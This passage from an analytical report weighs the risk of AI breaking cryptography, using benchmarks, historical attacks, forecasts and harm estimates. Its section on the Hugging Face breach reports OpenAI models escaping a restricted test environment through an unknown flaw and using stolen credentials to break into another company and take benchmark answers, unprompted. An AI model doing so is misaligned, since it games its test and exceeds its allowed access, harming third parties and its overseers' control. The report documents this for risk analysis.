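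By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 flaws in them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found 1,587 were real, though only 1,094 were as severe as the model had rated them.

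Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested the company's claims against the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks. Most of them measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working attack, and on that skill Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

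Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 organizations were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in computing credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms.

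The UK's AI Security Institute could not tell from its tests whether Mythos Preview could attack a defended target, Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT. In July, another company's models accidentally provided some evidence of how well AI does against such targets.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) tested several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, the company made them less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test environment had no direct internet access, but it did have a service for installing software packages.

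The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might store the benchmark's answers. They used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to break into its production systems and take test solutions from a database.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that spread to several internal clusters over a weekend and produced more than 17,000 recorded events. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Its own AI tools detected the intrusion and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than days.

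In a later update, OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts on other services using credentials left exposed in public. In describing the incident, neither company mentioned cryptanalysis. This is only mild evidence that an AI system would prefer hacking to code-breaking, because the models were taking a hacking test and may not have had a mathematical attack available. But the incident shows that AI can already escape a restricted environment and enter another company's systems through software flaws and stolen credentials, without anyone telling it to.

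### Persuading people

AI is also getting better at persuading people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again.

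The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to a person's writing speed and message length. Normally the AI sent nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54.

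The last experiment comes closest to fraud because participants gave away real money. They could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

No one in these experiments was trying to steal a password. The participants had agreed to a conversation, whereas an employee can ignore an unexpected message. The experiments also used text, while the recent growth in Mandiant's figures is in voice calls. But a fraudster needs only one person to act once, so it hardly matters that most of the AI's effect on opinions had gone when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, and their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

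AI also helps defend against fraud. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls.

### What only a mathematical break offers

For most purposes, AI already provides easier ways to gain access than attacking the mathematics of cryptography. But some kinds of access are possible only through a mathematical attack, or are much better when gained that way.

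| Route | Opens old recordings | Traces left with the victim | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Rarely, since fresh session keys are soon deleted | Usually some, in system logs | A patch and a cleanup |
| Stolen key or password | Only with older key-exchange methods | Logins that may look normal | Revoking the key or password |
| Deceived employee | No | Messages, calls and the employee's memory | Alert staff and a second check |
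| Broken key exchange | Yes | None | Migration, but only for new traffic |
| Broken signatures | No | Whatever the forged software or website leaves behind | Migration to another scheme |

Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion into its systems because the attackers left thousands of events in its logs, but someone who decrypts recorded communications leaves no comparable trail. A mathematical break also works against the best-defended targets and can expose many victims at once. Two historical cases show how much these advantages matter.

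In May 2012, security researchers announced that they had discovered Flame, espionage software that had infected roughly a thousand computers, mostly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. The Washington Post reported that the United States and Israel had developed it. Once inside an office network, Flame could spread by posing as Windows Update, the service that delivers Microsoft's security fixes. Windows accepts an update only if it carries a valid signature from Microsoft, and Flame's fake updates carried one.

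The makers forged the certificate without stealing Microsoft's key. They had found a Microsoft licensing service that still issued certificates using MD5, a hash function that Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues had broken in 2004. A signature covers only the fingerprint that the hash function computes from a document, so if a harmless certificate and a dangerous one have the same fingerprint, a signature on the first is also valid on the second. Marc Stevens, a cryptanalyst at CWI, examined the forged certificate and concluded that its makers had used an unpublished version of the attack.

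Flame is therefore a clear exception to Shamir's law. The forgery worked even on computers with every available update, because it attacked through the update system. But Flame first needed a foothold in the network, which cryptanalysis didn't provide. Two years earlier, Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, had carried valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. Flame's forgery also depended on an algorithm that Microsoft should have retired years before, and Microsoft blocked the certificates within about a week of the public learning about Flame.

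The other case concerns mass eavesdropping. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, published in 2015 by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, introduced an attack called Logjam. The attack exploits the fact that most of the computation in the best method for breaking classic Diffie–Hellman depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it before looking at anyone's messages. In the earlier example with the prime 23 and the base 5, someone who writes out all 22 powers of 5 once can read every exchange that uses those two numbers.

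Many servers shared the same few primes. For a common 512-bit prime, the team needed a week for the computation shared by all connections using that prime, then about a minute for each connection. For 1,024 bits, it estimated that a state could build a machine for a few hundred million dollars that would finish the shared computation for one prime in a year. Completing it for a single prime would have let an eavesdropper read connections to 18% of popular secure websites, and completing it for a second would have done the same for 66% of the VPN servers of a common type.

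The team noted that leaked documents describe the NSA decrypting VPN traffic on a large scale, in a way consistent with such a machine. Nobody outside the agency has confirmed that one existed, and the NSA could have obtained keys by breaking into routers instead. But if the team was right, computationally intensive cryptanalysis was causing a major security failure while Shamir's law still seemed to hold, and the failure would not have appeared in any incident report.

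### When a break pays for itself

Logjam involves a large shared expense and then a small one for each victim, which suggests a way to compare the routes. Suppose a break costs $1 billion to find and set up and then $10 per key, while hacking costs $50,000 per target. These figures are assumptions, but the $10 is based on an estimate by Adrian and colleagues that each 1,024-bit connection would take one processor core about 30 days after the shared computation. At one or two cents an hour, that comes to roughly $10.

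If each target uses a single key, the break saves $49,990 per target, so it becomes cheaper than hacking after about 20,000 targets ($1 billion divided by $49,990). This result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumption | Targets needed before the break is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $1 billion up front, $10 a key, $50,000 to hack a target | 20,000 |
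| The upfront cost is $100 million | 2,000 |
| Each target uses 1,000 keys | 25,000 |
| AI lowers the cost of hacking to $1,000 a target | 1 million |
| Better defenses raise the cost of hacking to $1 million a target | 1,000 |
| AI finds an attack for $100,000 that needs no special machine | 2 |

If each connection uses a fresh secret, the number of keys per target can grow quickly. At 5,000 keys per target, breaking the keys alone costs as much as hacking the target, so the break never saves money. The same is true at 100 keys if AI lowers the cost of hacking to $1,000.

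Most criminals have more use for hacking than for code-breaking. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, played a part in 48% of the breaches that Verizon studied. A gang has to get inside a network to lock its files, so reading the traffic isn't enough. Verizon puts the median ransom payment at $139,875. At that amount per victim, a gang would need more than 7,000 payments to cover the cost of a billion-dollar code break.

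It is harder to tell whether cryptocurrency thieves would choose code-breaking over hacking. If a wallet's key stays offline, hacking may not be an option at any price, so breaking the code would pay off whenever the loot exceeded the cost. But thieves can get around well-protected keys too. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the web page where its staff approved transfers, so the staff signed the fraudulent transfer themselves, using keys that stayed secret.

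A police force or a small intelligence service with a few hundred targets would also do better to hack them. A large state that wants to read the messages of millions of people would do far better to break the encryption, provided that each key is cheap to break. So would a state with only a few targets if it wants messages that they have deleted.

An AI system acting against its operators would have little reason to pay a large upfront cost, given what OpenAI's models achieved with the computing power they already had. The exception, for such a system and for criminals, is the case in the last row of the table, where AI finds an attack that runs cheaply on ordinary computers. Nearly everyone would have a use for such an attack.

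The comparison omits some factors that would change the answer. Hacking gives the attacker control of a machine as well as its data, but every intrusion risks discovery, and a scandal could cost a government far more than $50,000. A break is also useful for only a limited time. At the Internet Society's estimate of 4,000 RSA keys a year, a state would need five years to break one key for each of 20,000 targets. By then many targets may have switched to post-quantum cryptography, and the state could read only their old recorded traffic.

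### If AI makes software safer

Hacking may not stay easy. Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as happened with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input to make it fail. When fuzzers appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but developers now rely on fuzzers to catch mistakes early. Developers can likewise use AI to find and remove flaws in new code before releasing it, so attackers never see those flaws.

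There are signs that this could work. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with the previous model two Firefox versions earlier. The modest result for curl is also encouraging, because it may show that repeated checks can remove most of the flaws that current models can find, although a stronger model could find more.

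Patching is much slower than finding flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of those reports were recent, but some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software.

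Users then have to install the patches. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws that attackers were already exploiting, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start using a new flaw, on average, about a week before its patch appears. Over the next few years, AI will therefore probably make most targets easier to hack and so lower the relative value of a mathematical break.

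Later the effect could reverse. The wolfSSL flaw let an attacker forge certificates without any mathematics. On patched devices, an attacker must instead steal a key, deceive a certificate company, find another bug or break the signature scheme. As the bugs run out, the other options become more attractive. In the example above, raising the cost of hacking from $50,000 to $1 million per target cuts the break-even point from 20,000 targets to 1,000, a plausible number for a large intelligence agency.

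But safer software alone wouldn't make break-ins that difficult. Verizon found a human element in 62% of breaches, and attackers who faced better email filters switched to phone calls. If AI gets better at deceiving people while software improves, most organizations will still be easy to break into through their staff. A mathematical break would become more useful mainly against the minority that protect both their software and their staff well, such as intelligence services, and states have the strongest reasons to attack those.

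If the best-defended organizations finish migrating to post-quantum cryptography before their software becomes very hard to hack, an attack on RSA or elliptic curves will be most useful for reading traffic recorded earlier. An attack on ML-KEM would become more useful over the same period, because more traffic would depend on ML-KEM and the other ways in would become harder.

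## What evidence should change minds

In April 2026 Project Eleven, a company that works to protect digital assets from quantum computers, awarded a one-bitcoin prize for the largest quantum attack yet on elliptic-curve cryptography. Craig Gidney, a quantum-algorithms researcher, reports that a programmer, Yuval Adam, then replaced the quantum computer's output in the winning program with random numbers, and the results looked the same. The program's success was therefore no evidence of what quantum computers can do.

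An observation supports one view over another only if it is more likely under that view than under the other. By this test, much of what AI did in 2026 looks less decisive, and a few things look more decisive.

### A worked update

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the worried view that, by 2036, AI will find a way for ordinary computers to break a public-key scheme at a key size in use today. Then AI breaks a candidate for a signature standard, as Claude did with HAWK. Suppose such a break had a 40% chance of happening this year if the worried view is right and 10% if it is wrong.

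In 1,000 imagined worlds, the worried view is right in 50, and the break happens in 20 of those. The view is wrong in the other 950, and the break happens in 95 of those. The break happens in 115 worlds in total, and the worried view is right in 20 of them, so seeing the break raises the view's probability from 5% to about 17%.

The result depends on the break being four times as likely under the worried view. This number, the likelihood ratio, is easy to get wrong. By Bernstein's count, schemes that survived the first round of NIST's first post-quantum contest were later broken at a rate of about 6% a year. At that rate, and if breaks are independent, there is about a 43% chance that at least one of the nine candidates in the current contest would be broken within a year, even without AI. If the worried view raises this only to 60%, the ratio is 1.4 and the 5% becomes 7%. A broken candidate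 was therefore unsurprising. The way it was broken is more informative, because a model found the attack in 60 hours, directed by someone who was not an expert on lattices.

Counting the same cause several times is a worse mistake. Anthropic announced its attacks on HAWK, AES and LEA on the same day, all found by one model. Someone who gave each attack a likelihood ratio of 4 and multiplied the ratios would get 64 and jump from 5% to 77%. But after learning that the model could find one such attack, they should have been much less surprised by the other two.

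### Observations ranked by strength

The ratios below are rough judgments. Each row starts again from 5%, and a ratio below 1 counts against the worried view.

| Observation | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Models score higher on a cryptanalysis benchmark | 1.2 | 6% |
| AI improves an attack on a cipher with rounds removed | 1.5 | 7% |
| The cost of the new quantum attack on lattices falls close to that of older attacks at real key sizes | 3 | 14% |
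| AI finds a classical attack that removes ten bits of security from a public-key scheme at a size in use | 10 | 34% |
| Someone uses an AI-found classical attack to recover a public challenge key of a size in use | Settles the question | 100% |
| Researchers prove a new hardness result about a related problem | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Models stop improving at cryptanalysis for a year | 0.7 | 3.6% |
| A large, documented search finds nothing | 0.5 | 2.6% |

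Better attacks on reduced-round ciphers rank low as evidence, partly because people who doubt the risk expect them too. Human specialists posted a similar improvement on seven-round AES a day after Anthropic did. Progress against a cipher with one number of rounds is also a poor guide to progress when a round is added. The best attacks before July took about 2^16 steps for five rounds of AES, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, so the second added round multiplied the work by a larger factor than the first. A worthwhile attack on eight rounds would be much stronger evidence than another speed-up on seven.

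For the lattice algorithm, the most relevant evidence would be a large drop in the number of quantum operations it needs to break ML-KEM-512. That number is far above 2^1,000 and would have to fall to around 2^140 for the algorithm to compete with older attacks. Even then, the attack would need a quantum computer, so it would only indirectly support the view that AI code-breaking is a serious risk, by showing that AI can turn an asymptotic result into one that matters at the sizes used in practice.

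If AI found a classical attack on ordinary curves about a thousand times faster than the best published one, the ten-bit speed-up would be harmless in itself, but the long record of failed attacks would no longer be a good guide to what AI can find. The best published attack is essentially a method that John Pollard described in 1978, before anyone used the curves for cryptography.

### What CryptanalysisBench measures

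*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) sorts 191 schemes, most of them former NIST candidates, into two tiers. The first tier has 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second has 142 schemes, all but four of which have no known practical attack. Each scheme in the second tier appears at full strength and in up to three weakened versions, which the team aimed to make breakable in between 2^30 and 2^80 operations. A separate challenge set contains versions of well-known ciphers, such as seven-round AES, with enough rounds removed that an attack exists on paper but nobody can run it. Three members of the team work at Anthropic.

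The model gets a scheme's source code and two hours. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the requests that the rules allow an attacker to make, such as encrypting a chosen message. The model has to submit a script that, for example, recovers the key or forges a message, and the graders run it against fresh keys. In some tasks, the script only has to tell two kinds of encrypted message apart, which it could do half the time by guessing. It therefore has to be right in at least 17 of 20 trials, which guessing would achieve about one time in 800. A scheme counts as broken if either of the model's two attempts succeeds.

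| Model and time limit | Known practical attack | Most weakened | Medium | Least weakened | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four other models, 2 hours | 65–76% | 14–22% | 9–14% | 7–9% | 4–7% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2 hours | 86% | 36% | 24% | 17% | 9% |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 96% | 49% | 31% | 23% | 16% |

The full-strength column makes the models look better at cryptanalysis than they are. In the two-hour runs, the five models together broke 14 full-strength schemes, but ten of the breaks exploited bugs in the sample code and two exploited vague specifications. Only SpoC and KINDI had design flaws, and NIST had dropped both years earlier. SpoC skips an initial scrambling step when the message and its accompanying data are both empty. An attacker who requests one empty message and one short message can work out the cipher's internal state and run the cipher backward from there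 to recover the key. KINDI's designers had left out a standard safety check because they believed they had proved it unnecessary, but Mythos 5 found the proof was wrong.

Scores have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 9 of the 49 schemes in the first tier, Opus 4.6 broke 30, Opus 4.8 broke 36 and Mythos 5 broke 42. But attacks on these schemes are public, so a model may reproduce one from its training data instead of working it out. The team tested for this with AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Researchers published an attack on it in May 2026, after the reported end of every tested model's training data. The attacker sees the scheme's core function applied to one secret under several public settings, and having fewer settings makes the task harder. The published attack needs 11 settings and takes about 33 hours. Two models succeeded with 25 settings, using a trick that isn't in the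 paper, but none succeeded with 15 or rediscovered the paper's main method.

That result fits Aumasson's view that models recombine known tools, but it also fits the view that models are improving and can't yet do more than that. Higher scores in the first tier would therefore do little to show which view is right. It would help more if models found further design flaws in full-strength schemes or made any progress on the challenge set.

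The benchmark may also become harder to use. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tests, and the team could test Mythos 5 only because some of its members were Anthropic researchers. If outsiders can test only weaker models, published scores could level off while the best models keep improving.

### Public challenge keys

A public challenge invites anyone to break a key or solve a problem like the one behind a key. In 1991 the RSA company published a list of numbers for people to factor, and later added the 2,048-bit RSA-2048. It stopped offering prizes in 2007, but people still use the numbers. Anyone can check a claimed answer with one multiplication, without trusting the solver or understanding the method.

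The company Certicom set similar puzzles for elliptic curves in 1997. Solvers had finished the 109-bit ones by 2004, and the next size, 131 bits, takes about 2,000 times as much work. The Technical University of Darmstadt challenges solvers to find short vectors in lattices of more and more dimensions. A team using graphics processors reached 180 dimensions in 2021, while the best known attacks on ML-KEM-512 involve searches in about 400.

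These puzzle series can reveal a new method before it threatens anyone. Better hardware and software normally raise a record by a small step, as when coding agents used a known factoring method to go from 829 to 896 bits. A 1,536-bit number would take that method about three million times as much work as an 896-bit one. If someone factored a 1,536-bit number next year, they would almost certainly have a better algorithm or a large quantum computer.

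Claude's attack on HAWK recovered two challenge keys, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. Recovering a key is the strongest kind of evidence that an attack works, but these keys were for a small version of a scheme that nobody used.

Unsolved challenges are weaker evidence of safety. Anyone can see the public keys for many early bitcoins, so those coins are an unofficial challenge with an enormous prize. If they stay where they are, thieves probably have no cheap attack on the elliptic curve Bitcoin uses. But a state with an expensive attack would also leave the coins alone, as would a laboratory that had agreed to keep its findings secret.

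### A false alarm in August

Claims that nobody can test on a computer need more patience. On 6 August 2026, the Cryptology ePrint Archive posted a draft by Simon (2026), *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. If correct, the algorithm would have given quantum computers a fast attack on the lattice problems behind most post-quantum cryptography. Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services had credibility because his quantum algorithm from the 1990s led directly to Shor's.

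The problem is to find a secret number d. A quantum computer receives many samples, each combining a random number x with x + d in a single quantum state. Measuring a sample directly gives only one of the two numbers, which is useless alone, so the computer has to process many samples together. In 2004 Oded Regev showed that a fast solution would also solve certain lattice problems.

Nobody could test the algorithm. Bernstein (2026) estimated that it needed more than n^13 qubits, which is already ten trillion when n is 10. He remarked that an extremely slow algorithm is often very hard to distinguish from one that doesn't work. He also described a more general version that includes much faster cases, but took no position on whether either version worked.

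The checking happened largely in public. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (Ivezic, 2026) describes a chat server where Bernstein, Apon, Elena Kirshanova and others went through the proof with Simon. By 9 August they had found gaps in two of its lemmas. The next day Apon said one lemma was clearly false. Simon posted a revised draft on 11 August, and Apon replied that night with a one-page counterexample.

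The algorithm could still have worked even though its proof was faulty. On 15 August, *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* (Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, 2026) ruled that out. Each sample comes with a random label needed to interpret it, and after an early step Simon's algorithm uses only about the leading third of each label. Gupte and colleagues proved that any algorithm of this type that keeps so little of the label can determine whether d is odd or even hardly better than by guessing. They also released a version of the proof that others can check by computer with the proof checker Lean. Ragavan had earlier helped Simon with part of his draft.

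Two days later, Guo and Yang (2026) added in *Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm* that proving all four of Simon's lemmas would not by itself show that the algorithm is correct. Simon revised the draft again in October, but the refutation still holds.

Ivezic expected the checking to take months, but it took nine days. According to the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, the claim "made everyone freak out for about a week". A similar claim by Yilei Chen in 2024 also lasted only days. Since drafts like these appear even when no such attack exists, an unchecked one should shift opinion only a little, whoever wrote it. There was good reason to believe the attack on HAWK much sooner, because it had recovered keys.

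The August check was quick because Simon had published the algorithm. Outsiders can't check the weaknesses announced in December the same way, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods.

### What a failed search is worth

A serious search that finds nothing should reassure a worried person, but only in proportion to its chance of finding something. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that the worry is justified. If it is, a search would have a 50% chance of finding a weakness, and if it isn't, the search would find nothing. An empty result should then lower the 5% to 2.6%. If the search had only a 5% chance of finding a weakness, an empty result should lower it only to 4.8%.

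CryptanalysisBench shows that a model's failure to break a scheme can be misleading when the time limit is short. No model broke SIKE in two hours, although researchers had published an attack that broke it in 2022. When the limit was 16 hours, Mythos 5 broke it in 8.9 hours. The extra time led to 57 new successes across the benchmark. In about 49 of them, the model had already found the weakness during the shorter run but had not finished the attack. A laboratory that reported only the two-hour failures would have made these schemes look safer than they are.

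The instructions a model gets also affect what it finds. If Anthropic had stopped when Claude first dismissed AES as too hard, it would have recorded that the search found nothing and missed the seven-round attack.

This is why CIRG wants laboratories to report which systems they attacked, what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each one received. The reports should also give the key sizes, the model, the computing time and the instructions. As a control, laboratories should run the same search on a scheme with a known weakness. A recently broken scheme such as AIMer makes a better control than SIKE, because its weakness is less likely to appear in the model's training data. Reporting failures would also help readers judge the successes, since three successful attacks in four attempts would be far more impressive than three in a hundred.

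The need to keep some results secret makes full reporting harder. If a laboratory listed its failures against every major algorithm except one, readers would guess that it had found a weakness in that one. It could avoid this by leaving out several algorithms or by reporting after a fixed delay, but both would make the reports less useful.

### Which thresholds 2026 crossed

AI has clearly crossed the two lowest thresholds for changing doubters' minds. Benchmark scores have risen sharply, and models have improved attacks on reduced versions of AES, LEA and Serpent.

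The lattice threshold has not been crossed. The new algorithm is only weeks old, and nobody has published a version nearly as efficient as older attacks at the key sizes used in practice. CIRG expects improvements soon, so the next year should be informative either way. If strong models and many specialists work on the algorithm and it still needs more than 2^1,000 operations, people worried about ML-KEM should worry somewhat less.

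The December statement and press reports that it concerns elliptic curves make it fairly likely that AI has crossed the threshold for a classical speed-up at a key size in use, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Only a small group knows how many bits of security the attack removes or from which curve. A doubter should move toward the worried view, but by less than if the companies had published the attack.

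Nobody has publicly recovered a challenge key at a size that standards bodies recommend.

Evidence in the other direction is thinner. Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, as a doubter would have predicted, but it has not disclosed enough about the effort to justify a ratio as low as 0.5. Its theoretical results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices. The proof of VP ≠ VNP barely counts, because no cipher relies on it. Progress has not stalled, since Mythos 5 broke more schemes than any earlier Claude model and the theoretical results from the autumn went further than those from July.

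### Surveys, markets and bets

Nobody appears to have surveyed cryptographers about code-breaking by AI. In the closest survey, the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (9 March 2026), Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts when a quantum computer will be able to break common public-key cryptography.

Prediction markets rarely mention AI either. One exception, "Will AI or AI-assisted math break AES-256 before quantum computing does?", appeared on the play-money site Manifold in December 2025, listed beside Manifold's *Which arrives first*. It stood at 16%. The price also depends on how the market pays out if neither breaks AES-256, so it does not necessarily imply a 16% chance that AI will.

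Other questions cover AI without mentioning it, since any method counts. Manifold's *Will the prime factors of RSA-2048 be known before 2030?* stood at 12% in May 2026, and its *Will the prime factors of RSA-1024 be known by 2030?* stood at 21% in March, before the September factoring records. Anyone able to factor RSA-2048 could also factor RSA-1024, so these prices imply that if RSA-1024 is factored by 2030, there is a better than even chance that RSA-2048 will be too. That is odd, because factoring RSA-2048 with known methods on ordinary computers takes about a billion times as much work. Either the traders were expecting a quantum computer or a new algorithm, or too few people were trading for the prices to mean much.

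About 40 people on the forecasting site Metaculus answered *When will it cost less than $1000 to calculate the private key* (2020), a question about 2,048-bit RSA. In October 2024, their median answer was July 2040. Two months later, the site showed August 2045, with half of the probability between 2033 and 2063. This forecast is too uncertain to show whether AI has changed anything.

The remaining forecasts are explicitly about quantum computers. In August, Polymarket's *Quantum breaks Bitcoin by ___?* gave a 2% chance by the end of 2026 and 9% by the end of 2027, but only a quantum attack counts. If AI found a way to steal bitcoins with ordinary computers, the market would still resolve to "No". Mattsson (2023), in *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?*, offered a bet with the same restriction. Bernstein (2026) recalls estimating in 2023 that a secret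 quantum computer had a 50% chance of breaking RSA-2048 by 2029, and that a public one had a 50% chance by 2032. He warned then that people often ignore advances in algorithms.

Matthew Green and Filippo Valsorda have made a more revealing bet. According to daily.dev's summary, they are betting on whether ML-KEM-768 or the elliptic-curve exchange X25519 will break first by the end of 2040. Green expects lattice cryptanalysis to break ML-KEM-768 first, while Valsorda expects quantum computers to break X25519 first. The loser donates $5,000 to charity. A second bet, for $1,000, is on whether ML-KEM-768 will fall below 128 bits of security. Implementation flaws don't count. If neither scheme breaks, nobody pays the main bet. One commenter in *A bet on whether ML-KEM-768 or X25519 will break first*, a forum thread posted by figsoda, put the chance of that at about 60%.

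In *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, Hall, who has backed Valsorda with $1,500 of side bets, says the main bet is on whether Shor's algorithm will break X25519 or classical cryptanalysis will break ML-KEM-768. By that description, neither side was betting on a classical attack on elliptic curves, the kind of attack the press reported in December.

In May, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) proposed a prediction market on when people will factor the RSA numbers. Similar questions about the elliptic-curve and lattice challenges, counting solutions by any method, would show more directly how forecasters react to news about AI. The blog also points out that insiders make prices more accurate but may drive other traders away. In these markets, the insiders would be the few people who know what the laboratories found, and a sudden jump in the price for a particular curve could reveal to attackers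 which curve to target.

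## How much weight the scenario deserves

A rough estimate of the risk is the product of three numbers: the chance that AI finds a practical break of a deployed scheme by the end of 2036, the chance that an attacker can use it before people migrate, and the harm it would add to what attackers can already do by other routes. A break is practical if a state whose machine performs 10^18 steps a second could use it to recover a key within a year, without a quantum computer. The estimate condenses the five tests of likelihood, harm, uplift, warning and repair. It counts harm only in money, so anyone who worries mainly about surveillance would need to weigh that separately.

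### A doubter's figures and a worried writer's

The doubter and the worried writer below are imaginary, and all their figures are assumptions.

| Schemes | Whose figures | Chance of a break | Chance of use before migration | Extra harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and elliptic curves | Doubter | 10% | 20% | $10 billion | $200 million |
| RSA and elliptic curves | Worried writer | 60% | 70% | $500 billion | $210 billion |
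| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Doubter | 2% | 20% | $10 billion | $40 million |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Worried writer | 20% | 90% | $500 billion | $90 billion |
| AES and hash functions | Doubter | 0.01% | 20% | $100 billion | $2 million |
| AES and hash functions | Worried writer | 1% | 60% | $1 trillion | $6 billion |

Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, which is a reason to doubt the threat to the older public-key schemes. Valsorda's reading of the NSA's December advisory gives more reason to worry. The advisory tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the longer P-384 and P-521 but doesn't flag RSA, so Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The inference is plausible but not strong. As Matishak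 and Martin note, the guidance doesn't state that anyone has weakened those algorithms, and the NSA hadn't approved any of them for national security systems anyway.

Soghoian (2026) collects other hints in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, says the company received a briefing, and he advises people to assume that the problem affects both RSA and elliptic curves. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, though he added that cryptographers define "broken" differently from most people. All of this is weaker evidence than a published attack, but 60% isn't an absurd figure.

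The harm figures for public-key schemes depend mostly on cryptocurrency. The doubter estimates $10 billion, about seven thefts the size of the one at Bybit, and assumes attackers could have hacked most other victims anyway. The worried writer estimates $500 billion, a little over half the value of all bitcoin. Both expect more harm from a break in AES, since no other layer would protect the data. The worried writer also thinks an attack on ML-KEM would almost certainly come in time to be useful, because much of the internet will only just have adopted ML-KEM.

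Dividing the worried writer's figures by the doubter's shows where they disagree.

| Schemes | Chance of a break | Chance of use before migration | Extra harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA and elliptic curves | 6 times | 3.5 times | 50 times | 1,050 times |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | 10 times | 4.5 times | 50 times | 2,250 times |
| AES and hash functions | 100 times | 3 times | 10 times | 3,000 times |

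For RSA and elliptic curves, the gap between the worried writer's estimate and the doubter's comes mostly from their different figures for extra harm. If the doubter accepted only the worried writer's harm figure, the doubter's estimate would rise from $200 million to $10 billion. Accepting only the higher chance of a break would raise it to $1.2 billion. Harm remains their largest disagreement as long as their harm figures differ by more than a factor of six. For AES, they disagree mainly about whether AI can do the mathematics at all.

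Across all three groups, the doubter expects about $240 million of harm and the worried writer about $306 billion. Someone torn between them should weight each total by how likely it is to be right, rather than settle on a middle figure such as $9 billion. A 10% chance that the worried writer is right makes the expected harm $31 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. Americans reported $16.6 billion of losses from online crime to the FBI in 2024. The expected yearly harm from code-breaking would match those losses only for someone who found the worried writer at least as credible as the doubter.

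### How long migration takes

Past migrations to new cryptographic algorithms were slow. Pimpale, in AI Frontiers, cites NIST's figure of 10 to 20 years for one to spread through existing systems. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at that pace the current migration would end between 2034 and 2044.

Whether an attacker can use a break depends largely on whether it comes before the target system has migrated. Suppose a break comes by the end of 2036, is equally likely to come in any month until then, and reaches attackers at once. The chance that it comes before a system has migrated then depends only on when that system finishes migrating.

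| Systems | Finishing date | Chance that the break comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | Mid-2027 | 5% |
| Cloudflare's | End of 2027 | 10% |
| Those that follow Google's recommendation | End of 2029 | 30% |
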